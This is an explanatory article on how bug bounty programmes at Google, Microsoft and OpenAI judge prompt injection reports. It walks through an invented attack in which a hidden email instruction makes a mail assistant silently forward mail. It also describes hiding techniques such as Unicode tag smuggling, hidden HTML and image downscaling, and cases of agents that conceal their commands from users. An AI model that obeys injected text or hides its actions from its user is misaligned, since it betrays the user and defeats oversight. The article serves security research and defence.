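# Prompt injection and system prompt extraction in bug bounty programmes: what counts as a reportable flaw

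## What prompt injection is and what a bug bounty pays for

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. Google has run one continuously since November 2010, and companies that sell AI assistants now run them too. Prompt injection is an attack on products built around large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Someone places text where the model will process it, and the model follows instructions in that text that its user or developer did not intend. Most reports earn nothing, but Meta paid $90,000 for a report of one such attack on its Muse agent, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. OpenAI's top reward for any kind of flaw is nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical cases, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

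### How data comes to act as an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The user of an assistant sees a conversation, but for every reply the application around the model assembles one long document. The document opens with the system prompt, in which the vendor or developer sets out what the assistant is for and what it must not do. Then come the earlier turns, the user's request, and whatever the application has fetched for the task, such as an email, a web page or another program's output. The application tags each part with its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking that the tags are meant to convey, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's messages and the model should treat fetched material as information, never as instructions.

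Nothing in the model enforces that ranking. Security engineers often compare the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against the comparison. A language model has no separate place for commands and data. It only predicts the next token, so he thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

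Systems mixed commands and data long before AI. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes how callers could once manipulate the telephone network by whistling into the handset. That ended when a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel. The remedies for language models are weaker. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) altered fetched text so that its origin was visible throughout, and found this a strong defence with little effect on the model's ordinary work. However, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

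Ye and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a small classifier to recognise, from the model's internal states, which tag was in force. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags. But when they put text in the style of a user's request inside the tags for fetched material, the classifier mostly identified it as user text, because the models relied on how a passage sounded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

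Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 worked in any of 129 scenarios, the result behind The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That figure comes from Anthropic's own documentation and covers only a fixed set of scenarios. A parameterised query blocks every input of the kind it guards against, whereas some attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded in the general test, and an attacker who can email a hundred thousand people needs only a small success rate.

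### From text to action

On its own, a model produces only text. An assistant can act because its developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the details it requires. When the model outputs a request to use a tool (a tool call), ordinary software runs it with the permissions the user has granted and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The software can check that the request is well formed and that the account allows it, but in a simple design it has no record of which sentence in the input led to the request.

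An attacker who controls one sentence that the model reads can act with the user's permissions. Engineers call this a confused deputy, where a component with privileges carries out a request for someone who lacks them. David C says the attack could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

The same injected text can be harmless in one product and serious in another. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides an attack into a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If a model can read a poisoned web page but can only answer its user, the worst outcome is a bad answer. If it also has a mail tool, it can send the user's documents to a stranger. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel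 Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, said that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real-world actions.

### Who writes the text, and who suffers

In a direct injection, the user types the injected text. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's instructions and give them a discount at the shop's expense. Prompt extraction, the attempt to make a model reveal its system prompt, is often done this way too.

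In an indirect injection, a third party with no access to the victim's session leaves text in an email, a document or a web page that an assistant later processes for someone else. The user is usually the one harmed, but not always. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the system to approve it. The recruiter gets a false score, and honest candidates lose their fair chance. An indirect injection is covert if the victim does not see it before it takes effect.

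A jailbreak, by contrast, is when a user gets the model to break its content rules in the user's own session, and there may be no victim. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Maxime, in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, reproduces his test that an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Other sources define the term differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains it in terms of a third party who misleads the model, while Ye and colleagues also include jailbreaks in which the user's text imitates a higher-ranking source.

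This loose use of the term can mislead bug hunters. When Google opened an AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed prompt injections as out of scope. That is fair for a prompt that affects only the person who typed it, but wrong for hidden injections that alter a victim's account, which Google has accepted since 2023. Bug hunters do better to state who wrote the text and who was harmed than to rely on the term "prompt injection".

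### How a vendor sorts reports

A programme's published rules set its scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports. When a report arrives, the vendor triages it, first assessing whether it is valid, in scope, new and serious. Most reports fail this assessment. According to Google's *Welcome to Bug Hunter University*, about 90% of submissions are invalid. The proportion was similar for Meta's Muse, with eWEEK reporting 64 valid findings among more than 630 submissions.

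In *What is a security vulnerability?*, Google asks reporters for an attack scenario that explains why the behaviour is dangerous and how it affects the application in practice, rather than starting from a definition of a flaw. Being able to upload files to a web server is a vulnerability on some sites but an intended feature of Google Drive. A report that an assistant changed mail settings needs the same context, because the user may well have asked for the change.

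According to Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, triage first separates security vulnerabilities, significant abuse risks and non-issues. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google's example is a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. A spammer could use the feature to build a large database of targets, so the sensible response is to keep it but limit lookups. Google considers abuse significant only if an attacker can scale it up or if it has privacy consequences, so a single case of refund fraud would not qualify.

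Vendors began paying for abuse reports later than for security reports. Google had rewarded some abuse reports for about two years before formally inviting them in *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (Brown and Henson, 2018). OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March alongside its security programme, and the two teams may pass reports to each other.

A content problem is an answer that is false, offensive or against the vendor's policy, given to the person who asked for it. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, such complaints go through a separate reporting channel and earn no bounty. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

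Prompt injection has features of both classes of flaw that earn money, security vulnerabilities and abuse risks. It can breach a particular person's account, as a security vulnerability does. But if no one can remove the underlying weakness, it also resembles an abuse risk, which is inherent in a useful feature and can only be mitigated. Google first placed its criteria for AI reports in its abuse rules, and OpenAI lists third-party injection under its safety programme. SecurityWeek noted that Google has since put the rewards for abuse and security issues in AI products into a single table. The class may decide which team handles a report, but in both classes the reporter's case depends on harm to someone.

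### A mail assistant that does too much

Take an invented case. A vendor offers an assistant that can read a user's mail and change the settings of the mailbox.

1. An attacker sends the user an email that looks like a supplier's newsletter. It also contains text that the mail program does not display.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail.
3. The application fetches the messages and adds their full contents, including the undisplayed text, to the model's input, after the system prompt and the user's request.
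4. The model writes the summary. It also follows the attacker's text and issues a tool call to create a rule that forwards all incoming mail to the attacker's address.
5. The mail service finds that the assistant has permission to change settings, and it stores the rule. Nobody asks the user to confirm.
6. The user reads an accurate summary with no mention of the rule. Copies of new mail go to the attacker until someone notices the rule and deletes it.

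Real products have come close to this. Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case produced by the company's own automated attacker. A user asked a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent came upon a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. People would soon notice a resignation letter, but a forwarding rule can work unnoticed for months, and the ordinary-looking summary helps to conceal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested for this kind of concealment, because users tend to look only at an agent's final response. Contestants succeeded against all 13 models.

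Suppose a reporter reproduces the forwarding rule on test accounts and submits a report. The vendor must first decide whether the report is in scope, which depends on the product as well as the kind of attack. The vendor then checks whether the injection was hidden from the user, since text that is invisible on a phone may be visible on a desktop, and a notice on screen may have announced the new rule. The report also has to show what the injection changed. Hidden text alone proves little because, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses, an injection can be present without the attack succeeding. The rule itself in the mailbox settings is stronger evidence than the assistant's statement that it created one.

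Reliability matters because models vary from run to run, so one success may be luck. OpenAI asks that an attack of this type be reproducible at least half the time. Severity depends on what the attack exposes. A rule that forwards every message could expose password resets and bank correspondence, while one limited to newsletters would expose very little. Novelty matters too, because the vendor may already know that its assistant can create forwarding rules without confirmation. Google, for example, pays nothing for issues it already knows about.

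## Which prompt injection reports the main programmes accept

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all accept reports of prompt injection in which the attacker harms someone else. They differ on which harms count and which products they cover, and only Google has required that the victim be unable to see the injected text. Someone who finds the forwarding-rule flaw in a mail assistant therefore needs to read that vendor's current programme rules before writing the report.

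### Google's criteria of 2023

Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for reports about AI products on 26 October of that year, in a table that marks each attack scenario as in or out of scope. The company drew on exercises by its AI red team, staff who attack Google's own systems to find weaknesses. The prompt attacks category includes any adversarial prompt that influences a model's behaviour in ways the application's developers did not intend. That description would cover many odd chatbot answers, so the individual rows determine which reports are in scope.

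Google's first row covers only injections that are "invisible to victims" and that change the state of the victim's account or assets. A report fails if a visible sentence in an email makes an assistant delete a calendar, because the victim could have seen the attack coming. A report also fails if hidden text only makes the assistant answer in rhyme, because the account doesn't change. Google did not define assets, but the word presumably includes files and connected devices.

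Data theft fits this row badly, because an attacker can copy a mailbox without changing it. The table's data extraction row covers only training data. In 2023, a researcher whose injection leaked a victim's messages had to rely on a general row near the end of the table, which accepts any behaviour that clearly meets Google's ordinary standard for a security or abuse issue.

Google also accepted injections into tools when someone uses the response to make a decision that directly affects "victim users". The effect must be direct and the victims must be users, but the injection doesn't have to be invisible or change an account. The requirement that victims be users could be a problem in David C's example of the CV with a hidden instruction, because the recruiter uses the tool but the rejected candidates may never have used the product. A report on such a tool would be safer if it described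 the recruiter's loss as well as the candidates'.

Some prompt injections might qualify under a category in Google's criteria separate from prompt attacks. It covered inputs that reliably make a model misclassify something in a security control, provided an attacker could exploit the mistake. Text that gets a phishing email past an AI filter could meet that test even if it changes nothing in the victim's account. Extracted system prompts qualified only if they contained sensitive information.

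The exclusion of jailbreaks covers false, misleading or forbidden content that a person generates "in your own session". If hidden text on a hotel's web page makes an assistant recommend the hotel to a traveller, this is not a jailbreak, because the traveller did not write the text, but nothing in the traveller's account has changed either. Google's row on poisoned training data covers a similar case, in which an attacker steers the model's answers in a victim's session. Google accepted such a report only if the answer went on to change the victim's account or data, so it would probably have rejected the hotel report unless the assistant also booked the room.

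Google excluded the use of an AI product to cause harm that other tools already make possible. Its examples are finding flaws in open-source software and answering a harmful question whose answer is already online, so the exclusion is aimed at users who misuse a product themselves. It should not apply to a report of the forwarding rule, because an ordinary email cannot change the recipient's mailbox settings.

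The same table appeared in the rules of Google's abuse programme, which set rewards by impact and probability. The probability rating took into account how likely the victim was to discover the exploitation. Evidence that the victim could not see the text therefore helped bring a report into scope and increase its reward.

### Why jailbreaks stay out

Google received over 140 reports in the first year under the criteria, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, which is similar to the rate across all of Google's programmes. Google paid out more than $50,000. These figures cover every kind of flaw in its generative AI products, so they do not show how many of the successful reports concerned prompt injection.

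Many researchers were more interested in jailbreaks, and they asked Google to include them. It gave three reasons for having left them out:

1. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess.
2. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same flaw.
3. A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and blocking all of them may be infeasible.

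Duplicates and endless variants are just as much a problem with indirect injection. An attacker can word a malicious email in countless ways, and David C doubts that there will ever be a complete fix. If those two arguments were enough to rule out a report, Google would also have to reject reports of indirect injection.

An indirect injection differs from a prompt that affects only the user's own session because it has a victim, and the vendor can check what happened to that person's account. It also often ends in a specific action that engineers can guard. If a mail service creates a forwarding rule without asking the user, the vendor can add a confirmation step and treat ten differently worded emails that exploit the missing step as one flaw. There is no such step to fix when a prompt makes a chatbot swear. OpenAI applies a similar test to flaws outside its listed categories, which it may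 reward case by case if they give a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

A jailbreak can hurt people outside the session, which weakens Google's reasoning. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the victims are elsewhere, and the harm could be far worse than a forwarded mailbox. Google conceded that jailbreaks have real negative effects. It planned to fund selected researchers to study them, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates, both of which it had cited as obstacles. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers can earn money from jailbreaks at both companies, but only through arrangements separate from the public programmes.

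### Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program

In April 2025 Google held an invitation-only hacking event for its AI products in Tokyo. It produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That was about half as many reports as in the whole first year, but about eight times as much in rewards.

On 6 October Google moved AI issues out of the abuse programme and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP). In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented it as a single set of rules that clarifies which AI issues are in scope. Researchers had found the old arrangement confusing, and two Google security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear" (quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

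According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the programme covers issues in which interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral. The attack on the mail assistant meets that definition because it works only if the model reads the email and follows it. An ordinary flaw in the assistant's login page would fall outside the definition. Reporters must also verify their findings themselves and explain the threat in plain language.

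The programme has eight categories, with the codes S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, the two kinds of issue whose rewards Google combined. SecurityWeek describes attacks of eight kinds:

- changes to a victim's account or data (S1, which Google calls "rogue actions")
- leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval
- theft of a model's parameters
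- persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment
- other exfiltration of data
- use of server-side features without authorisation
- persistent denial of service
- phishing by means of HTML code that persists on a Google-branded site, reaches other users and carries no warning that a user wrote it

Indirect injection could lead to several of these. For instance, an email might plant a false memory in an assistant that manipulates the victim's AI environment long after the email has gone. Two of Google's own examples involve injection, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The rules now explicitly cover data theft, which had no row of its own among the prompt attacks in 2023.

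The wording on account changes also differs from the old version. TechRadar quotes S1 as covering attacks that modify the state of a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", and the quoted sentence does not mention invisibility. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives a shorter version of the same definition, which does not mention invisibility either. Under this wording, a visible injection could qualify if it did enough damage, while a hidden one that made a trivial change might not.

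Press accounts conflict on this point. According to heise online's *Google*, the 2025 list of qualifying bugs includes injections that are invisible to the victim and change the status of the victim's account. This wording nearly matches the 2023 condition, so heise may have taken it from the older criteria, or Google may have kept it somewhere in the longer rules. A bug reporter loses nothing by assuming the stricter version applies. Proof that the victim could not see the injected text also answers the objection that an attentive user would have stopped the attack.

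None of the eight categories clearly matches the 2023 rule on decisions. Someone who reports an injection into a tool that screens applicants would have to connect the false result to a change in a victim's account or data, or fit the report into another category. If the only effect is a wrong score, the report is less likely to be accepted than it was in 2023.

### The press reports that Google excludes injection

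Infosecurity Magazine, like SecurityWeek, claimed that prompt injections are out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers want). Taken literally, that would exclude two attacks that Google gave as qualifying examples, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that steals an email summary.

Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, who run the programme at Google, describe it differently. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, their poster abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists the exfiltration of sensitive data and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection" among the things the programme covers. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026) also puts prompt injection first among the risks that the programme addresses.

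Google said it made the exclusion because it considers a bounty programme the wrong format for content-related issues. The exclusion therefore covers direct injection that only produces forbidden content, but not indirect injection. It also should not cover a case where a user's prompt returns another customer's private data, because that leak harms the other customer.

Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that content complaints go through each product's feedback function because it captures the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A vulnerability report usually calls for a different fix, such as a confirmation step or a narrower permission, and goes to the engineers who can build it.

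Google's position on indirect injection has stayed much the same in 2026. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes it as an evolving threat to users of Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, and notes that it may succeed without direct input from the user. Gavish does not expect Google to reach a point where it can call the problem solved. A company that held that view would lose a steady source of warnings if it refused reports of such attacks.

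Google's changes in 2026 have been to programmes other than the AI VRP. Its open-source programme has stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 5 October 2026). Some highly rewarded reports submitted to the Google and Alphabet programme from December onwards will become public automatically (Google, *Expanding Transparency*). The Chrome programme had already added reward categories for AI features in 2025, so a reporter who finds an injection in the browser's own assistant may need to check those rules as well.

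### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft opened its bounty programme for AI products on 12 October 2023, two weeks before Google published its criteria. Microsoft's current rules, in *Copilot Bounty Program*, exclude prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This rules out most jailbreaks, because they affect only the person who types the prompt. Microsoft reviews complaints about content separately.

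Under Microsoft's published severity classification for AI systems, an injection has a serious security impact if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. The severity also depends on how much the victim has to do, such as clicking a link, but not on whether the victim could see the injected text. The classification has a separate entry for attacks that only influence the model's output, which would include the hotel recommendation.

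Microsoft's definition directly covers data theft, which Google's first criteria did not, but "privileged actions" probably doesn't cover every change to an account. An injection that creates a forwarding rule uses a permission that an outsider lacks and exposes private mail. One that changes the colour of the victim's calendar also uses the victim's permissions, but a reporter would struggle to describe the result as a security impact.

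Several of Microsoft's other exclusions could rule out an injection report. The company typically does not pay for flaws that require extensive or unlikely actions by the user. It sends vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so the reporter should show what the flaw lets an attacker do in Copilot itself. It also excludes patterns or categories of vulnerability for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Microsoft could in principle apply that exclusion to all prompt injection, since vendors are always working on defences against it. A report that identifies a specific missing control, such as a setting that the assistant can change without confirmation, is harder to dismiss on that ground than one that demonstrates the general weakness again.

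Scope also depends on which Copilot the reporter tested. The standing programme covers the consumer assistant on the web, in Edge, Windows and the mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. It requires a personal account. Copilot in Outlook came under a different programme for work and school accounts, which Microsoft ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 for participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. That programme had the same rule about harm to other users, and it also excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built themselves.

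OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has the most direct description of indirect injection. It covers attacker text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, making it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The rules name both the company's browser and ChatGPT Agent, along with similar products. The text does not have to be invisible, and the harmful action does not have to change an account, so an agent that sends an embarrassing message to the victim's employer would fit.

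For agent behaviour outside the listed categories, OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm". Flaws that give people access to data or functions beyond their permissions go to its separate security programme. Reporters whose tests involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, must comply with the terms of the third parties concerned, because OpenAI cannot give permission to attack another company's systems.

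Meta accepts at least some injection reports, since it gave an award for the attack on Muse. The table compares the rules of the programmes that have set detailed conditions for injection.

| Programme | Required victim | Required effect | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, criteria of 2023 | Someone who cannot see the injection, or a user whom a decision directly affects | A change to the victim's account or assets, or a decision based on the tool's response | Content in one's own session; known issues; harm already possible with other tools |
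| AI VRP of 2025, as described by TechRadar and SecurityWeek | The person whose account, data or AI environment the attack affects | A change with a clear security impact, a leak of sensitive data, or another listed effect | Content issues, including jailbreaks and direct injection that only produces content |
| Microsoft, Copilot | A user other than the attacker | Theft of that user's data, or privileged actions on the user's behalf | Injection that affects only the attacker; extensive or unlikely user actions; patterns already under broad mitigation |
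| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | The person whose agent the attacker's text hijacks | A harmful action or a leak of sensitive information, reproducible at least half the time | Jailbreaks; breaches of content policy without demonstrable safety or abuse impact |

### The mail assistant under each set of rules

Google's 2023 criteria would have covered the email that makes the assistant create a forwarding rule, because the new rule changes the state of the account. The reporter would have had to show that the injected text was invisible to the victim, but not that any mail had reached the attacker.

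Under the AI VRP, the forwarding rule counts as a rogue action with an obvious security impact, and the copies of private mail count as a leak of sensitive data. A Gmail mailbox would fall in the flagship product group. A single panel considers both the abuse and security tables and pays the highest reward available, so the reporter would not have to choose between categories.

Google's two sets of rules differ when the case changes slightly. Suppose the hidden text only makes the assistant move newsletters to another folder. This changes the account, as the 2023 wording required, but it is hard to see a clear security impact. If the attacker instead writes the forwarding instruction in ordinary black type at the foot of a long email, the 2023 rule would have excluded the attack if the victim could see the instruction. The S1 wording, as TechRadar quotes it, would not exclude it, although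 a panel might still ask why the user failed to notice.

Microsoft would recognise both a privileged action on another user's behalf and the theft of that user's data. However, its standing Copilot programme does not list Outlook used with a work account, and the event that did has closed. A report of a flaw there may still qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy.

The case would qualify at OpenAI if the assistant were an OpenAI agent with access to the victim's mail and the attack worked reliably. The forwarding rule is a harmful action, and the mail it sends out contains sensitive information. If the mailbox belonged to another provider, the reporter would have to use accounts and testing methods that that provider's terms allow.

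A vendor might object that its assistant can create forwarding rules by design. GitHub's bounty rules address a similar objection about Dependabot, its service for updating a project's software libraries. According to GitHub's *Ineligible submissions*, running arbitrary code in an update job is not a flaw, because GitHub designed the jobs to do that inside a sandbox. Escaping the sandbox to reach private network resources or other users' data is a vulnerability and earns a reward. GitHub's *Raising the bar* also advises newcomers to build a working proof of concept before they submit. For the mail assistant, that proof should begin with an email from a second test account that has no access to the mailbox. If the reporter typed the instruction into the assistant instead, the assistant would appear to be doing what its user asked.

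## Establishing that the victim could not see the injection

In the invented mail-assistant case, the mail program does not display the attacker's text, and the victim gets no on-screen notice of the new forwarding rule. The programmes treat these two differently, so a reporter who only calls the attack "invisible" leaves triage to guess which one they mean.

### Three meanings of "invisible"

In the plainest sense, the victim cannot see the text however carefully they read. It might be white on a white background, or consist of characters that the screen does not draw.

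In other attacks, the text is legible but placed where the victim has no reason to look. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes two examples in Google's Gemini products. An attacker can put an instruction in the field that identifies a browser to a web server. The server writes the field to its log, which Gemini Cloud Assist later summarises for an administrator. An attacker can also plant a search query in a victim's browsing history, which Gemini uses to personalise its answers. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing*, points out that an instruction could also go unnoticed in the disclaimer at the bottom of an email.

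A victim can miss an injection even when its text isn't hidden. In a demonstration listed in *Pwn the Enterprise*, an email from an outside account hijacked Microsoft Copilot although the user never interacted with the email, so the attacker had no need to disguise the instruction.

The third possibility is that the victim does not see what the assistant does. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes an email that posed as a routine request for a company backup. It caused an agent connected to Google's Antigravity platform to look for the private keys that give access to the user's other machines. The agent concealed its commands, and the user approved the theft without understanding it. Padilla Soqui's employer, Straiker, sells protection against attacks like this one, so its account deserves some caution. The email's disguise as normal business did not make it invisible.

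Google's 2023 rule applies the words "invisible to victims" to the injection and treats the change to the account as a separate condition. Text clearly counts as invisible if the victim cannot perceive it. Text in a server log probably counts too, because the rule depends on what this victim sees and not on what someone could find by searching, though a panel might disagree. A sentence in plain view does not count, even if it makes the assistant create a forwarding rule without telling anyone, unless Google takes "prompt injection" to mean the whole attack from the email to its effect.

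SecurityWeek lists leaks of sensitive information "without user approval" among the attacks that Google's current AI programme covers. The programme's wording on account changes, as quoted in the press, does not mention visibility. Approval applies to the action rather than the injection, and a user cannot approve a leak that the assistant never shows them. Padilla Soqui's case would be harder to classify, because the user did approve something.

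Neither OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* nor Microsoft's Copilot programme requires the injected text to be hidden. Proof that the victim could not see the injection therefore strengthens a report to either company but does not decide whether the report is in scope.

### Where the reader's view and the model's input part

Most methods of hiding an injection in an email work because the software that displays the email to the user drops something that the software passing it to the model keeps.

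An injection can be hidden in characters that do not render. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters computers display, includes a block of "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters. Using them to hide messages is called ASCII smuggling. Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* cites the Unicode rule that a program unfamiliar with tags should show nothing in their place and leave the neighbouring text unchanged. Models can still interpret them, which Promptfoo attributes to their presence in training data. The model therefore receives text the victim cannot see if the application passes on every character, as Gemini's does according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. An application can prevent this by deleting the tag characters before the text reaches the model.

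The sender of an HTML email can hide text from the reader by setting the type size to zero, matching the text to the background or placing it beyond the edge of the screen. The mail program applies this styling when it displays the message, but the model receives the raw markup, in which the hidden sentence looks much like any other. Researchers at Forcepoint X-Labs tested this on a single email summariser with no defences, and ReversingLabs reports that the hidden HTML changed the summaries without any sign of tampering. The test shows that the method works in principle, but a commercial product may clean its input.

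Web pages can contain comments that browsers don't display, and documents carry metadata such as an author's name or a description. An application that extracts only the body text gives the model roughly what the reader sees, but one that passes on the whole file also includes the parts that the reader's program leaves out. Tenable's log entry is an example, because it began as a technical field that visitors to the website never saw.

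Applications often shrink a large image before giving it to the model, and this can reveal text that was not legible in the original. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the others. If the width and height both shrink by a factor of four, one pixel in 16 survives. An attacker who alters only those pixels controls the whole of the smaller image and leaves fifteen-sixteenths of the original untouched. Methods that blend neighbouring pixels make the attacker's calculation harder but do not always prevent the attack. Because the text may become legible only after resizing, someone who inspects the file the victim received may not find it.

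Press accounts sometimes confuse these methods. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) illustrates ASCII smuggling with a prompt in the smallest available font, which is a styling trick. The difference matters when fixing the flaw, because a filter that deletes tag characters would not remove tiny text.

### What the reporter has to show

The best evidence is a recording of the victim's screen next to the model's input for the same message. An outside reporter can usually record the screen but not capture the input, because vendors do not show users the full document that the application assembles. When styling or the choice of characters hides the text, the raw source of the email is a reasonable substitute for the model's input. For a resized image, the reporter also needs the picture at the size the model receives.

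Comparing outputs also helps. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni placed screenshots of a calendar entry beside Gemini's description of it, both taken from the invited user's account. The visible title was "Meeting", but Gemini added that the meeting was optional. A second invitation without the hidden characters would strengthen this evidence. If Gemini then gives only the visible title, the extra words must have come from the hidden text rather than a hallucination. The vendor can confirm this from its own records if it logs the raw input. FireTail, the security company behind the research, built a detector that examines that input before and during tokenization.

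The recording should run from the arrival of the message to the effect of the attack, and include:

1. the notification and the preview line in the inbox
2. the whole opened message, down to the footer
3. the user's request and the assistant's complete answer
4. every notice, warning and confirmation box, with the time at which it appeared

An instruction hidden at the top of an email could still appear in the inbox preview, which is easy to forget. Marketers routinely hide a sentence there so that it shows up only in the preview. White text may become legible in a dark colour scheme, and a screen reader will usually read it aloud.

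Tag characters also look different in different programs. In the comments on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), one reader reported that the same character appeared as a box in one place, a boxed question mark in Chrome and a blank space in Notepad. Another saw groups of symbols in Chrome that seemed to match the hidden letters. Mark Liberman, the linguist who answered him, asked for his machine, operating system and Chrome version, which triagers will also want to know.

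Settings matter as much as software versions. *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (The Hacker News, July 2026) described a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant that let a malicious browser extension fake a click and start one of nine fixed tasks, including one that reads the user's mail. This was not a prompt injection, since the attacker could not supply any text, but it shows how much the interface can change a case. By default, an approval box appeared before the assistant read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran silently. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. A reporter who records only the latter has shown what happens to users who switched it on. The report should say so and include a run with the default settings.

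A victim who sees a confirmation box may still not know what they are approving. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* warns that hidden characters can defeat human review, because people forward, copy and approve text without knowing what it contains. Models can also produce such characters in their answers. The recording therefore has to show the exact wording of the box. The victim has a fair chance to refuse if the box names the forwarding address, but not if it asks permission to "finish processing your mail".

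### FireTail and the calendar invitation

Google has rejected a report even though nobody seems to have doubted that the text was hidden. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at FireTail, found that tag characters in a calendar invitation could change what Gemini told the invited person. He could replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's identity. According to vict0ni, the victim did not have to accept the invitation first. FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action, according to Cyber Security News.

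According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google's reason was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the attacker still has to fool a person into doing something. Google added that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

The first part of that answer fits the demonstration fairly well. Gemini gave false details about a meeting, but it did not delete an event or send anything to the attacker. Under the 2023 criteria, still in force when FireTail reported, Markopoulos had proved that the injection was invisible but not that it changed the victim's account. He might have had a stronger case under the separate rule on decisions, since people use an assistant's answer to decide whether to attend a meeting.

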